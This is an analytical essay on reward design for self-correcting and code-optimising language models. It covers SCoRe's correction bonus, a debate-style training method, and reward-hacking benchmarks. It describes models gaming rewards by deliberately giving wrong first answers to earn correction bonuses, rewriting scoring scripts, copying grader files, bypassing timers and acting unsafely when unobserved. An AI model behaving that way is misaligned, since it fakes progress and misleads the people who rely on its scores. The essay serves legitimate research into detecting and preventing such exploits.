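In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a "drug" to Snake, a video game in which a snake grows whenever it eats and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. A normal seed earned 20 points and lengthened the snake by one square. In the strongest version, the drug earned 120 points but added eight squares, which made the rest of the game harder. Q-learning agents trained with the drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds and had lower total scores than agents in a game where the drug had no effect.

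Whether the drug was the best choice depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. Eight seeds lengthen the snake as much as one drug and earn 160 points, compared with 120 for the drug, so the seeds are better without discounting. But these agents had a discount factor of 0.9. If each seed takes five steps to reach, the eight seeds are worth only about 48 points when the agent eats the first one.

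Behzadan and colleagues describe addiction as chasing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total, but their formal condition requires the drug to have the higher *discounted* value. An agent that is addicted by that condition is making the best choice for the return it learns to maximise. They also derive a condition that would guarantee addiction and write that their strongest drug meets it, but with their numbers it doesn't, because 5.6 would have to be greater than 60. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that taking the drug was optimal, and they suggest that the agents had settled on a poor policy that more exploration might have improved.

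### Language models in grid worlds

Learning failures and reward exploits can also occur together. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of grid-world safety tests into text and gave them to language models. The models often scored well on the visible reward but badly on a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning widened the gap because already competent models settled on a rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one.

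Metoyer considers this the closest parallel to the reset experiment, but notes that in at least one of the tests, where the agent can tell whether a supervisor is watching, the unsafe strategy also earns more of the reward that training maximises. Better exploration would therefore not steer a model away from that strategy, whereas Metoyer's agents would have earned more by finishing the task.

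## Language models rewarded for improving on a first answer

Suppose a language model answers a maths problem, gets a chance to revise its answer, and earns a bonus if it corrects a mistake. The wrong first answer is a deficit, and the bonus rewards the model for relieving it. Because the model writes both answers, it can create the deficit itself, and could earn more by learning to get the first answer wrong.

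### Models that learned not to revise

The best-known bonus of this kind is part of SCoRe, a training method from Google DeepMind. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method because models of the time often made their answers worse by revising them. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of a set of competition maths problems on its first attempt, but its accuracy fell to 41.4 percent after a follow-up message said that the solution might contain an error. It had corrected 4.6 percent of the answers and changed 15.8 percent from right to wrong.

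Training on examples of successful corrections helped little. Ordinary reinforcement learning made both answers more accurate, but the second improved no more than the first because the models learned not to change their answers. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to get those problems right the first time and change nothing. Only learning to correct mistakes helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong.

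SCoRe tries to make correction the more attractive strategy. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, each right answer earns 1 and the second answer also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (r2 − r1)

Here r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so correcting a wrong answer adds 10 points, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 10, and the bonus is otherwise zero.

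### When a wrong first answer pays

Suppose a designer adds up all these rewards and trains both answers on the total:

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2

If α is greater than 1, a right first answer lowers the total.

| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |
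| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is one-sided scoring, because the bonus pays for removing the error but nothing charges the model enough for making it.

A model that deliberately gives a wrong first answer may fail to correct it. If it would otherwise get both answers right, the deliberate error raises its expected reward when the model's chance of recovering is above two thirds for α = 2, or above 18 percent for α = 10. A model that could have given the right answer at once should recover much more than 18 percent of the time.

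### How SCoRe assigns the bonus

SCoRe avoids this incentive by not training the first answer on the total. As Kumar and colleagues clarify in the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2025, the first answer learns only from its own correctness in the second stage, and the bonus affects only the second answer. In other words, the discount factor γ between the two answers is 0. With any other γ, the first answer would learn from

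(1 − γα)r1 + γ(1 + α)r2

and a wrong first answer could pay once γα exceeded 1. Kumar and colleagues did try a γ of 0.8, with α at 1, and the model again learned not to revise. That test couldn't have revealed the exploit, because a right first answer still added 0.2 to the total. With α at 10, it would have subtracted 7.

Their results show no sign of the exploit. First-answer accuracy in maths rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent, the same level it reached when they trained without the bonus. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of two problems.

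When the bonus is assigned this way, r1 is already fixed by the time the model writes its second answer, so subtracting αr1 can't affect which second answer is best. On average, the bonus has the same effect on training as multiplying the reward for a right second answer by 1 + α, which is 11. It may therefore help by giving the second answer more weight, not by rewarding improvement itself. Without the bonus, revision raised accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 4.4, but removing the bonus also removed the extra weight, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

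### What SCoRe achieved and what followed

In maths, revising an answer lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Kumar and colleagues call this the first significantly positive result for a model correcting itself without outside feedback. Most of the change came from the model making fewer right answers wrong. The share of answers that revision changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent. In programming, the gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mainly because the model corrected more errors.

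Those results come from an earlier generation of models. After DeepSeek released its R1 report in January 2025, many researchers turned to training models to reason at length before answering. Kumar and colleagues note that multi-stage training and rewards for intermediate progress also appear in this later work.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (November 2026), Abbasloo and Cheng used SCoRe to train two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, again with α at 10. Both models' final answers improved. But SCoRe didn't make Qwen3-8B any better at defending right answers when it was given an argument against them. The model abandoned a right answer in 12.2 percent of all cases, compared with 10.3 percent before training.

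### Training a model to argue with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng's own method trains a model for that situation. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the correct answer. It then judges whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. A program checks the first answer, the judgement and the final answer.

A right first answer earns a reward of 1, a right judgement 0.4 and a right final answer 1. A right final answer earns 2 instead if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution itself. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer or stays wrong when the challenge was right. Unlike SCoRe, this method trains the first and final answers on one total reward, so a first answer can get credit for the correction that follows it.

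Abbasloo and Cheng recognise that a model could exploit this by making its first answer worse, and write that the exploit "has been observed in this codebase". They don't report how often it occurred or which version of the reward produced it.

The weights in the main experiments leave a model little to gain from giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. If the judgement is right, two right answers earn 2.4. A wrong first answer followed by a right final one also earns 2.4 if the challenge was wrong, but only 1.4 if the challenge was right. In training, 38 percent of challenges to wrong first answers were right. At that rate, a model that always started with a wrong answer and then corrected it would average about 2.0.

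One of the variants they tested rewards a corrected error more than two right answers. It gives only 0.5 for a right first answer and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself, so two right answers receive 1.9, and an error that the model corrects without help from the challenge receives 2.7. After 150 training steps, the model trained with this variant still got only one fewer of 327 first answers right than the model trained with the main version. So a model with an incentive to get its first answer wrong won't necessarily learn to do so, at least in one short training run.

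### Checking for spoiled first answers

The most direct check is whether first answers got worse, and they did not. Across nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Abbasloo and Cheng treat this only as a control, because training improved first answers under every reward they tried. The most informative comparison is with models trained on a single answer, since making that answer worse could not increase their reward. Those models reached 54.1 and 37.0 percent, so the bonus did not visibly reduce first-answer accuracy.

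SCoRe's first answers did lag on Gemma-2 9B, at 32.9 percent, but there are simpler explanations than the exploit. SCoRe doesn't reward the first answer during the first half of training, and about 5 percent of its first answers on this model were in a format the checking program couldn't read. Its results also varied widely between training runs.

Another check tests whether models inflate their final score by copying the challenger's answer. The final answer matched the challenger's 69 percent of the time when only the first answer earned a reward, but about 40 percent when the judgement also earned one.

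The strongest evidence that the improvement is real comes from a test in which Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answer, written by the original model, and the same challenge, written by an outside model. Their method still raised final accuracy by 6 to 14 points, and that gain can't have come from the trained models writing worse first answers.

These checks can't rule out deliberate errors on a small share of questions, because an average can rise while some answers get worse. Abbasloo and Cheng also point out that a model that rejects correct challenges would pass every check. Their models did become more stubborn after training. Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge 89 percent of the time, up from 53 percent, but it reached the correct answer after a correct challenge only 53 percent of the time, down from 84 percent.

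### Speed-ups over a slower baseline

The same problem arises when a model is rewarded for making a program faster. The usual score is the old running time divided by the new one. If a program takes 10 milliseconds, adding a 50-millisecond delay to the baseline produces a sixfold "speed-up" without improving the program.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that included making programs faster. Thaman counted exploits such as rewriting the scoring script and improving a self-reported running time instead of the real one.

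Thaman found exploits in between 0 percent of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). These figures include unrelated exploits, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader, so they don't measure how often models would slow down a baseline. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to that file, cut the exploit rate by 88 percent without making the models less successful at the tasks.

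In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and scored each kernel by its speed-up over a reference program. Their safeguards include checks for prohibited code and protection against kernels that reuse the reference program's outputs. This kind of score also rises if the reference program runs more slowly, so the reference has to run where the agent can't slow it down.

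### Comparing the repairs

Subtracting a baseline that the model can't change doesn't alter which answer earns the most reward. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) does something similar for GPU kernels by scoring them against the limits of the hardware instead of another program's running time. A fixed baseline protects only the "before" measurement, and agents in that study still made their kernels seem faster by bypassing the timer or exploiting its repeated runs.

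A separate measurement can catch such tricks. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a kernel as reward hacking if it is faster on a public test but no faster on a private one. A kernel that was five times as fast on the public test but only 10 percent faster on the private one would not count. The benchmark also reports the gap between public and private improvement, which helps identify such cases.

**The first answer can come from another model.** The learner can't spoil an answer it didn't write, but it may learn to correct only the other model's mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on fixed pairs of wrong and right answers, it got better at correcting the fixed first answers and worse at correcting its own. In programming, a model trained this way repaired another model's code almost as well as one trained with SCoRe (59.8 percent correct compared with 60.6). But when it revised its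 own code, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

**Limiting changes to the first answer.** SCoRe's penalty is a weight multiplied by the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. At the weights SCoRe uses, the penalty would not prevent the exploit by itself. Suppose the original model gets a question right 90 percent of the time. A new model that gave only the original's wrong answers would have a KL divergence of at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalty would be 0.23 points at the first-stage weight of 0.1 and 0.023 at the second-stage weight of 0.01. If the bonus counted towards the first answer with α at 10, a wrong first answer would gain 9 points. A penalty large enough to prevent that would also make it hard for first answers to improve, so SCoRe relies mainly on not counting the bonus towards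 the first answer.

**A designer can reward the final answer alone.** The model then gains nothing from making an error and correcting it, but it also gains nothing from being right the first time, which matters if people will use the first answer. Giving a smaller reward for a right first answer as well fixes this. Applying the bonus to both answers, αr1 for the first and α(r2 − r1) for the second, has the same effect, because the total reward becomes r1 + (1 + α)r2. With α at 10, two right answers earn 12 and a corrected error earns 11.

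The main objection to dropping the bonus for improvement is that models may again learn not to revise. In SCoRe, dropping it lowered final accuracy from 64.4 to 62.6 percent, or 9 problems out of 500. Abbasloo and Cheng's tests suggest that a bonus for correction isn't always needed. With 1 point for each right answer and no bonus, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy was 68.2 percent. Adding the bonus, the penalties and a stricter format rule lowered it to 59.9 percent. It reached 72.2 percent only when the model also had to judge the challenge and was rewarded for judging it correctly. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the judgement seems to have mattered more than the bonus for correcting an error.
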